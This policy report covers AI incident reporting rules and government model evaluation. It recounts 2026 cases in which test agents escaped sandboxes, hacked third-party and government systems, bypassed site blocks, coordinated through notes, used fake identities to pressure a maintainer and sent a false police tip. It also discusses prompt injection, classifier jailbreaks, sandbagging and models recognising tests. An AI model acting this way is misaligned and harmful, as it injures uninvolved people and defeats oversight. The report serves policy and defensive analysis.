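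Two hypothetical incidents help answer these questions. In one, a clinic uses an AI agent to sort its email. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent forwards patients' records to the attacker. In the other, a popular chatbot starts agreeing with users' delusions after its developer updates it.

Ordinary preparation works well for the clinic. Its security team can list the agents in use, limit the files each can open, keep logs and find out whom to call at the supplier. The logs need to record what the agent read and which model version it was running, because suppliers may change models without the customer noticing. A list of machines and data to protect is much less useful for the chatbot, since nobody is attacking them. The developer needs access to mental-health experts and a rule for how much harm justifies withdrawing an update.

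Detection is harder in both cases. The clinic's agent sends the records from its own account, with permissions the clinic gave it, so software that looks for malware or strange logins may find nothing. The chatbot case involves no intruder, so the signs would come from complaints, news reports or samples of conversations. One conversation might look merely friendly, so the developer would have to compare many from before and after the update. The Code's instruction that signatories check police reports, the media and social media is therefore better suited to detecting malfunctions than most cybersecurity routines are.

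Ordinary practice works best for containment. The clinic can disconnect the agent and cancel its passwords, and the developer of a closed model can restore the previous version of the chatbot, which is routine in software.

The next step in responding to a cyber incident is usually to delete the malicious program and repair the flaw that let it in. The clinic can delete the email, but the model will remain vulnerable to similar instructions in other emails. Only the supplier can retrain the model, and no supplier can yet promise that retraining will stop every such attack.

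Recovery also needs different methods. Restoring a backup would bring back the same vulnerable agent, so the clinic should reduce the agent's permissions and test it against many variants of the attack before reconnecting it. The chatbot's developer can restore the old version in a few hours, but that does not help a user who has already stopped taking medication on the chatbot's advice. Standard cyber recovery has no step for finding these users and getting them support.

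Returning to an old version can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A sensible team would save the model, its instructions and its logs before making changes. It needs to set up an archive in advance, because building one would be difficult while, for example, an agent is still sending out patients' records.

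### NIST's two workstreams and the Japanese guide

The two cases support the decision by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and CAISI to set up separate workstreams for attacks on AI and for misuse and malfunction. There is far less existing guidance to update for misuse and malfunction than for attacks.

If NIST's work on malfunctions concentrates on national security and public safety, as Raunak and Cihon proposed, it might still miss the chatbot, because a chatbot that harms many people one at a time may not look like a threat to either. NIST could avoid this by considering how many people an incident affects as well as how badly it affects each of them.

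The presentation gave no completion date for either workstream. In October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and CISA issued voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. Broader recommendations on misuse and malfunction would also have to help hospitals, schools and other users.

NIST can build on several existing resources that it presented to the workshop, including the Japanese institute's Incident Response Approach Book, a guidebook from the American technology investor IQT, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. The Japanese book, like the institute's other guides, is voluntary and does not require companies to report incidents. A shared approach would be useful because the same model may fail in Japan and the United States on the same day, and teams in both countries will work faster if they describe the failure in the same way.

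### Fast deadlines and careful analysis

The Frontier Model Forum warned at the workshop against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The concern is reasonable, because in the first days a company may not know whether an attacker, a faulty update or a customer's mistake caused the problem. The people best able to find out are also trying to stop it, and time they spend on a legal filing delays that work.

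The EU's staged reports deal with most of this objection. A company needs to give only basic facts at first, can leave gaps if it records them, and has until the final report to explain the root cause. California allows 15 days for the first report except in an emergency, which gives more time for analysis but delays warnings to other possible victims. For example, if criminals are using a jailbreak against several hospitals, sending an incomplete report on the second day is more useful than waiting until the fifteenth to send a complete one.

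Very short deadlines also have a drawback, because a report filed four hours after an attack may contain little beyond the fact that it happened. That can be enough for a power grid, where the authority might tell other operators to disconnect a product immediately, but it is less useful when a chatbot has been giving bad advice for weeks.

When a reporting deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. Both the EU's and California's deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. The EU's Code partly corrects this by requiring signatories to look for incidents and to give customers and outsiders a way to report them. After each incident, a regulator could also ask when the company should have noticed it.

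### Mandatory reports and candour

Companies may say less if they expect a regulator to use their reports against them. Under the EU's Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office must keep the information confidential. The law firm act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. The AI Office both receives the reports and investigates the companies, so a frank account of a failed safeguard could lead to difficult questions about why it failed.

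American officials face the same problem with critical infrastructure. On 12 November the AI task force discussed how to encourage operators to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that monitor their networks and exchange warnings, is due to expire in December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, companies will face more risk in using the voluntary systems just as the government is asking more of them to join.

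Purely voluntary reporting has the opposite weakness, because companies have the least reason to report their most embarrassing incidents, which are the ones the public has the greatest interest in. Reporting of serious harm therefore needs to be mandatory, with some way to detect companies that stay silent. The experts who drafted the EU's Code recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and the European Commission says the AI Office now has one. California protects certain employees who report dangers, but LawAI notes that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation, even though they may be the first to notice dangerous behavior in a model.

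Near misses call for a gentler approach, which American aviation has long used. Airlines must report accidents to investigators, while pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. AI has no equivalent that covers the whole industry. The Frontier Model Forum runs a secure channel for vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but developers control it, and it plays no part in mandatory reporting. A government could give a role like NASA's to an evaluator such as AISI or CAISI, which understands the technology and cannot fine anyone. Companies would have to trust the evaluator not to pass their reports to a regulator, and the evaluator would have to publish enough for other developers to avoid the same mistake.

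## How did governments respond to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents had broken into, or tried to break into, computer systems belonging to uninvolved third parties. Governments heard about most of these cases from the organisations responsible, sometimes months later. They responded mainly with questions, reviews and voluntary guidance. Australia, whose own systems an agent had entered, went furthest by announcing plans for a law.

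### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online and searched for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of internal data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents were working on separate tasks, but they left notes for one another and divided up the work. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

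Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. OpenAI traced the activity to its models and told Hugging Face the next day. It published a first account, OpenAI (2026), on 21 July.

That disclosure was fast, but OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes earlier chances the company missed to prevent the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the same hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The leaders handling the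 July problem did not know how significant the notes were. Staff had seen each warning, so better detection alone would not have been enough to prevent the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model, from the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra, gave itself administrator access in a separate test. OpenAI had said in July that no model planned for upcoming release took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These statements are compatible because the second model acted against OpenAI's own systems.

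### Anthropic's search of its records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified three break-ins the next day. On 27 July it tried to notify the three victims but could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

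Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

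Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had false information about where they were. This is a fair description of how each run began, but it fits the later stages less well, since Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest model decided to stop, but accepted that three unplanned cases can't establish a trend.

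In August, while gathering material for the research non-profit METR, Anthropic found a batch of records that its first search had missed. According to the cybersecurity news site SecurityWeek, they included a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned a larger set of records, using Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the first search had missed a case and the second relied on Claude to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

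### AISI's own incident

AISI made its own disclosure a week after OpenAI's. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several attempts came close and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

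The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic and shut down the exercise within an hour. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other authorities the same day, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service. It published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

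AISI reacted faster than any other operator in these cases, but this was partly luck. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and an agent that used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. The agents also didn't need to escape to reach the internet, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents what they must not do online.

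### The Australian health-statistics portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to answer a question about spending on medicines. The site repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent found ways around the blocks. It reached public and non-public files and wrote data to the system, according to The Paypers' *Australia probes OpenAI over AI agent health site breach* (2026). OpenAI said the material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. Neither the company nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached personal information.

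In August, while reviewing its agents' misbehaviour, OpenAI learned that one of them had breached an Australian government website in June. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the company told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general mailbox. Staff took another five days to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public in New York on 23 September. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*.

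Albanese criticised OpenAI for both the delay and the choice of mailbox. The criticism is justified, but the government was responsible for the last five days of the delay. A country that expects prompt reports from foreign developers needs to give them an address that someone monitors.

### Real websites and a false police tip

Anthropic published a set of milder cases on 9 October. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction on a real website. One model submitted a real government form when the practice copy failed to load, and another used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Federal, state and local agencies run several of the sites. Anthropic briefed the White House and informed each agency, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

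The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model practising on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. The department's system marked it as spam, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic found the message on 28 September and told the police in the week it published, as Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports. The police called the delay unacceptable.

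### From event to publication

| Case | Event | Operator noticed | Authority told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | Date undisclosed | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | Undisclosed; victims from 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Undisclosed | September |
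| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Week of 9 October | 9 October |

Most of the developers' delay came before they noticed the incidents. The police tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and the January break-in for months. Reporting deadlines would not have shortened this delay, because they start only once the company knows about an incident. They could have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI discovered the breach in August and sent its email at least ten days later.

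### Which rules covered the Hugging Face case

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The table shows when each law would have required a report, based on that date.

| Rule | Did it apply? | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 without the Code | Arguable | "Without undue delay" |
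| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No; the rules start in December 2027 | None |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 4 August, if it did |
| New York RAISE Act | No; it starts in January 2027 | 23 July, had it been in force |

The Code applies most clearly because its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks even if nobody is physically harmed. OpenAI would also have had to submit an update by 22 August. The Act's own definition is harder to meet because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and lawyers could dispute whether stolen credentials and code amount to serious harm to property.

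The Act's disputed research exemption would be a stronger defence for the internal research model, which did most of the damage, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had given to outside partners in June.

The Commission could argue that the deadline was earlier, because OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had seized control of one of its internal services. If this was a serious breach under the Code, the first report was due on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face's servers began. If it was only a near miss, OpenAI had no duty to report it, but the Code requires signatories to reassess their whole safety framework when near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.

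In California, loss of control would not have made the incident reportable, because nobody was hurt. A regulator could instead point to deception by the models. OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception for tests designed to provoke deception, because this test measured hacking. The regulator would still have to link the break-in to a risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI reported the case, the report is confidential.

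### What OpenAI filed

OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the European Commission about a different case, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and filled it with messages. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report, but did not say when or under which article OpenAI had filed it. There is no public record of a similar report on the Hugging Face case.

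Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required the filing, since the wiki case caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. Hennis suggests that the Code made it easier to file anyway, because signatories agree that a report does not admit wrongdoing. The timing looks less favourable for OpenAI, since Reuters had reported that its leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

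Hennis wrote before Albanese's announcement. Australia's ABC News has since reported that agents may have used the wiki as a staging post for the attack on the Medicare site, and that one note on the wiki concerned data from another Australian health agency. OpenAI did not say whether the cases were connected. If they were, the wiki was part of an intrusion into a government system, and it is much harder to see the report as a courtesy.

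Little of what the public knows about the incidents was disclosed under a legal duty. OpenAI volunteered its July announcement, its technical report and the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another research non-profit. Anthropic also volunteered its disclosures. AISI had no duty to report under any of these laws, because they apply to developers and operators and do not mention evaluators. The two companies were, however, required to answer the EU AI Office's formal requests. It is unclear whether the wiki report was voluntary or compulsory, because the Commission has not revealed its legal basis.

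Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well here, because one company's announcement led another to search its records. But the companies chose what to reveal and when. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, OpenAI had in some cases decided not to disclose malicious activity by its agents.

### What AISI and the developers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, having made three changes with help from the NCSC, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

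- Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and finer network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Live monitoring can flag or block an agent's actions while the test is running.
- Evaluators design each test on the assumption that the agent may exceed its task, and check that the task is solvable by the intended route.

The last change responds to a mistake in the July exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond its task. The mistake explains only part of the agents' misbehaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

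In October AISI tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. Researchers gave the model a summary of the attack so far, rewritten to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway. This weakens Anthropic's suggestion that clearer limits in the prompt would probably have prevented its own incidents. However, the experiment began with an attack already under way, so it tested whether the model would stop, and a clear prohibition at the start might still help.

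Anthropic tightened its controls in stages. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, along with some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also built a filter that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to hacking.

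OpenAI restricted access to the research model, delayed some training of its most advanced models, and committed to stricter isolation and to more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It is also centralising its incident response, which addresses the failure to connect the warnings from May and June.

### What governments did

The European Commission's formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic had not led to proceedings by early December. But the incidents gave the AI Office a reason to use its powers only weeks after those powers took effect.

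Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered an urgent review of how the country responds to AI-related cyber incidents and sought advice on whether OpenAI had committed an offence that the federal police should investigate. Within a week the government had told departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In November it proposed mandatory safety duties and a regulator. Of these measures, the check on old systems could bring the earliest benefit, because it also protects against human hackers and needs no cooperation from developers.

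The US government relied on the voluntary White House Accord and on CAISSI's October guidance for incidents during training and testing. Both address the right stage of development, but neither requires a company to tell any federal agency when an agent escapes containment.

Britain was in an awkward position, as both the host of an incident and an adviser on preventing them. Besides AISI's changes, the government planned separate work on containing such incidents. At the United Nations, 22 countries including Australia signed a joint statement on 21 September, two days before Albanese announced the Medicare breach, calling for global oversight of AI development.

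No government has given a public body the job of investigating such incidents independently, as many countries do for plane crashes. METR, a small non-profit, has partly filled that role. It examined the OpenAI case with Redwood Research and took on Anthropic's, and AISI planned to ask it for a review too. METR has the necessary skills, but it can't compel anyone to hand over records and is too small to handle many such cases at once.

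### Why testing itself caused incidents

The Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI break-ins all happened during tests of hacking ability. To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards, tell it to break into something and set tasks near the limit of its ability. Each of these choices makes the score more informative but also makes an accident more likely.

Very hard tasks seem to have been especially risky. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to each other. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it. Testers could reduce this risk by giving agents an acceptable way to give up and stopping runs that go on too long.

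OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked the behaviour. This is plausible, but a national centre needs to run tests with those safeguards off, so it has to replace them with its own isolation and monitoring.

The Medicare breach happened while an agent was looking up health spending, and the police tip while an agent was practising on web pages. Neither task was a hacking test, so a centre that applied strict controls only to its cyber tests would miss both kinds of case. Any test that connects a capable agent to the internet needs limits on what the agent may send as well as what it may read.

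Outside contractors are another weak point. Irregular built the exercises in which all four break-ins by Anthropic's models occurred, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. AISI has worked with Irregular on research. One configuration error by a shared contractor can affect several clients, so a government that buys evaluations should check for itself that the test environment is closed. This applies to the EU AI Office, which plans to rely on contractors for some of its testing.

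Tighter controls also affect the results. An agent with no internet access can't download the tools that a human attacker would use, so its score may understate the danger. AISI hopes to keep enough realism by allowing some connections and blocking others. Evaluators should add these controls to the settings they record, because a model tested in October under the new controls may look weaker than a less capable one tested in June.

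Smaller centres will find it hardest to make dangerous tests safe. AISI had its own security team and could call on the NCSC, but it still needed two months to make its most dangerous tests safe enough to resume. South Korea's institute, which has six technical evaluators, would take a serious risk by letting a model like Mythos 5 attempt hacking tasks with its filters off and a live internet connection.

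## Do government evaluations make frontier AI safer?

Government testers have found weaknesses in AI products that developers then fixed, so their work has made those products safer in specific ways. It is much harder to tell whether the testing has reduced the risks of frontier AI as a whole. Nobody has published a comparison of developers that work with AISI or CAISI and similar ones that don't, and the most detailed accounts of what the tests achieved come from the developers themselves.

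### What developers fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. The clearest case of an evaluation making a product safer involves two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. CAISI first thought they were useless to attackers because the product had other protections, but its team got past those by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking. CAISI deserves most of the credit for the repair, because it reported specific flaws that OpenAI had missed and then quickly fixed.

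AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was broader, and its effect is harder to isolate. From May 2025 AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with the two teams meeting about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some describing configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished. AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. But OpenAI also put more than 5,000 hours into other tests of these safeguards, and it does not say how much of the improvement came from AISI's work.

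Anthropic gave the institutes early versions of its classifiers, the filters that look for attempts to misuse its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one simple weakness, in which the classifiers let material through if a note falsely said that a person had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched this weakness and responded to a more sophisticated universal jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards, which could stop a whole class of attacks instead of a single one. It published no figures showing how much harder the new design is to break.

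All the organisations involved benefit if their cooperation looks successful. NIST cites the two posts as evidence that CAISI's research led to concrete security improvements, and the companies can point to them when politicians ask about safety. The technical detail makes the accounts credible, but neither company mentions postponing a release because of what the testers found. AISI later found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026. The tests seem to have made attacks harder without making the safeguards secure.

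### Warnings and shared tools

The evidence that tests have influenced policy is thinner. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI wrote in December 2025 that it had so far shared its results mainly with companies and within government. A minister said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the full report put evidence "at the heart of how we think about AI", but named no decision that it had changed. A year later AISI's directors warned Burnham in writing that capabilities might outpace human oversight, and Burnham called for international action. The warning may well have contributed to that call, though the agent incidents of that summer had already given any prime minister a reason to act.

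Shared tools are easier to trace. One is Inspect, AISI's testing software. Another is a classifier that detects conversations about misusing nuclear technology, which Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that the classifier already runs on Claude conversations and that early data suggest it works well. The company planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build their own. A private company could hardly have built the classifier alone, because much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is secret.

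### Models that recognise a test

A safety test would be misleading if models behaved well only when they thought they were being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about where each record came from, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

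The researchers, two of whom work at AISI, report the results as an AUROC. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would produce 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. Developers have since released stronger models, which can probably recognise tests more reliably.

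These figures are closer to an upper limit on how often models notice tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The choice of records can also bias the ranking, because every model judged real conversations with Claude to be more natural than those with other models. The study did not examine whether models act on what they notice.

Research is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test in their reasoning also refused more often and got inflated safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which researchers added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, with little or no effect on the answers. Models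 can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

In 2025, Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing internal patterns that seemed to represent fake or suspicious material. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. The model still did at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test recognition explained only part of its good scores.

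AISI's main response has been to make its tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it might run inside an AI company. Four models were given research tasks with opportunities to sabotage safety research. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely distinguish the imitation from AISI's real use of Claude Code, and the best was right 62% of the time. But they still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. Better software may not solve this, because a request to make an AI model less inclined to preserve itself looks unusual however realistic the setting.

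Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. When the models could reason before answering, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 suggested in 17.1% of cases that it might be in a test, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The researchers acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident it won't be caught. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That was probably the right decision, but it leaves a government with no result to use.

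A model might also hide a dangerous ability by underperforming. AISI had found no model doing this spontaneously by December 2025, but the models it tested are now more than a year old. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that AISI's detection methods may become less effective as models improve. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) evaluated ten such methods. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that a model could underperform to improve its chances of release or to escape monitoring, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can measure.

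All this weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. If AISI develops a jailbreak that produces accurate, forbidden answers, the safeguard has failed whether or not the model recognised the test. Successful attacks of this kind led to the fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the objection does not undermine those fixes. It casts much more doubt on a finding that a model did not try to sabotage anything. Li and colleagues recommend that testers publish a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results, which would at least help ministers judge how much weight to give a clean score.

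### What a test before release misses

METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release and that pre-release testing is not an adequate way to manage the risk. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face supports this. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a pre-release test would not have included it.

Testers may also get a different version from the one customers use. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released in November. Anthropic also had a more capable model in internal use. METR's results therefore probably overstated the released version's ability in AI research and understated what Anthropic could do with its internal model.

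But government testing can continue after a model's launch. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and CAISI's agreements cover released models too. Companies' internal use of models is harder to test. AISI's imitation of Claude Code addresses the right danger, but it cannot show what agents inside Anthropic do in their everyday work. METR came closer in a pilot in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

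### Depending on the companies' goodwill

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models may hesitate to embarrass it. The worry is reasonable, but some evidence counts against it. AISI disclosed in spring 2026 that it had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. The interruption to AISI's access that autumn had more to do with the American government than with any company's resentment.

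Companies have also voluntarily given AISI help that would be difficult to obtain by legal order. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI's tests. Anthropic let the government testers see the scores its classifiers gave each attempt, so they could see at once whether an attack was getting closer to succeeding, and at the busiest times Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day. A legally compelled company could hand over its model and then answer questions slowly.

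Under the voluntary arrangements, a company can limit its cooperation when a test matters most, such as before a rushed launch or after an accident. The EU's power to demand access would prevent this, although the Commission has not used it yet. A legal right to a minimum level of access would be most useful as a backup that testers rarely use.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

Neither institute publishes a list of the weaknesses it has reported and how the developer responded to each. The public learns about successful fixes when a company chooses to describe them, but has no way to learn about warnings that a company ignored. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often developers act on a finding, which is the most damaging gap in the evidence for government testing.

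Some of the secrecy is justified, and AISI does publish scores for named models, but the institutes could release a good deal more without helping attackers. For each major model, they could state how many serious weaknesses they reported, how many the developer fixed before release and how many it fixed later. They should also state whether they tested the fixes themselves, because repeating an attack and seeing it fail is stronger evidence than a company's assurance.

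### Four proposals for reform

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal access to models in Britain, with a separate regulator | Reliance on consent | A new public body; no reach over models kept abroad |
| An enlarged US centre, "CAISI+" | Too few staff and no secure computers of its own | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year |
| Federally funded research centres as assessors | The NSA checks models against its own standard | Extra time within a review of at most 30 days |
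| Private evaluators inside companies | Outsiders see little of internal use | Companies set the terms; few qualified people |

### A legal footing for AISI

The British government promised in January 2025 to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It has not done so. The aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. A statute of that kind would protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it, but would not give it a right of access to developers' models.

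Two parliamentary committees have called for stronger AI regulation. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator, according to Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. In November the Commons business committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of legal access to models and of independent checks on developers' claims. Under the business committee's plan, described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator could require independent verification, pause risky training or tests, and delay or prohibit a release. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept.

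Keeping AISI separate from the regulator is sensible. Engineers may speak more freely to a tester who cannot punish their employer, and the regulator could still act if talks failed. However, the regulator would need its own technical staff to interpret AISI's findings, and would probably have to recruit them from the same small group of people as AISI. Companies might also start sending lawyers to meetings with AISI if they expected its notes to reach the regulator.

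### An enlarged American centre

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes turning CAISI into a much larger "CAISI+" within the Commerce Department. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a director who could warn the president directly. Its annual budget would be roughly four to ten times CAISI's 2026 budget of about $15 million.

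Much of the money would pay for a highly secure computing facility, cut off from outside networks, where the centre could run a developer's model itself. Some tests need the model's weights, and others use nuclear secrets that the government cannot send to a company's servers. The facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the thousands that developers use for training. Security would be the hard part, because a building that holds several companies' weights would attract capable spy agencies. According to the memo, the centre should not hold the weights at all without adequate protection.

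More money would let the centre test more models and repeat its attacks after a fix, but it would not oblige anyone to provide a model. The memo recommends only that the White House study whether the centre needs rights of access or the power to demand documents, and report to Congress. Building the facility first and relying on voluntary access would risk an expensive laboratory with few models to test.

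### Federally funded research centres

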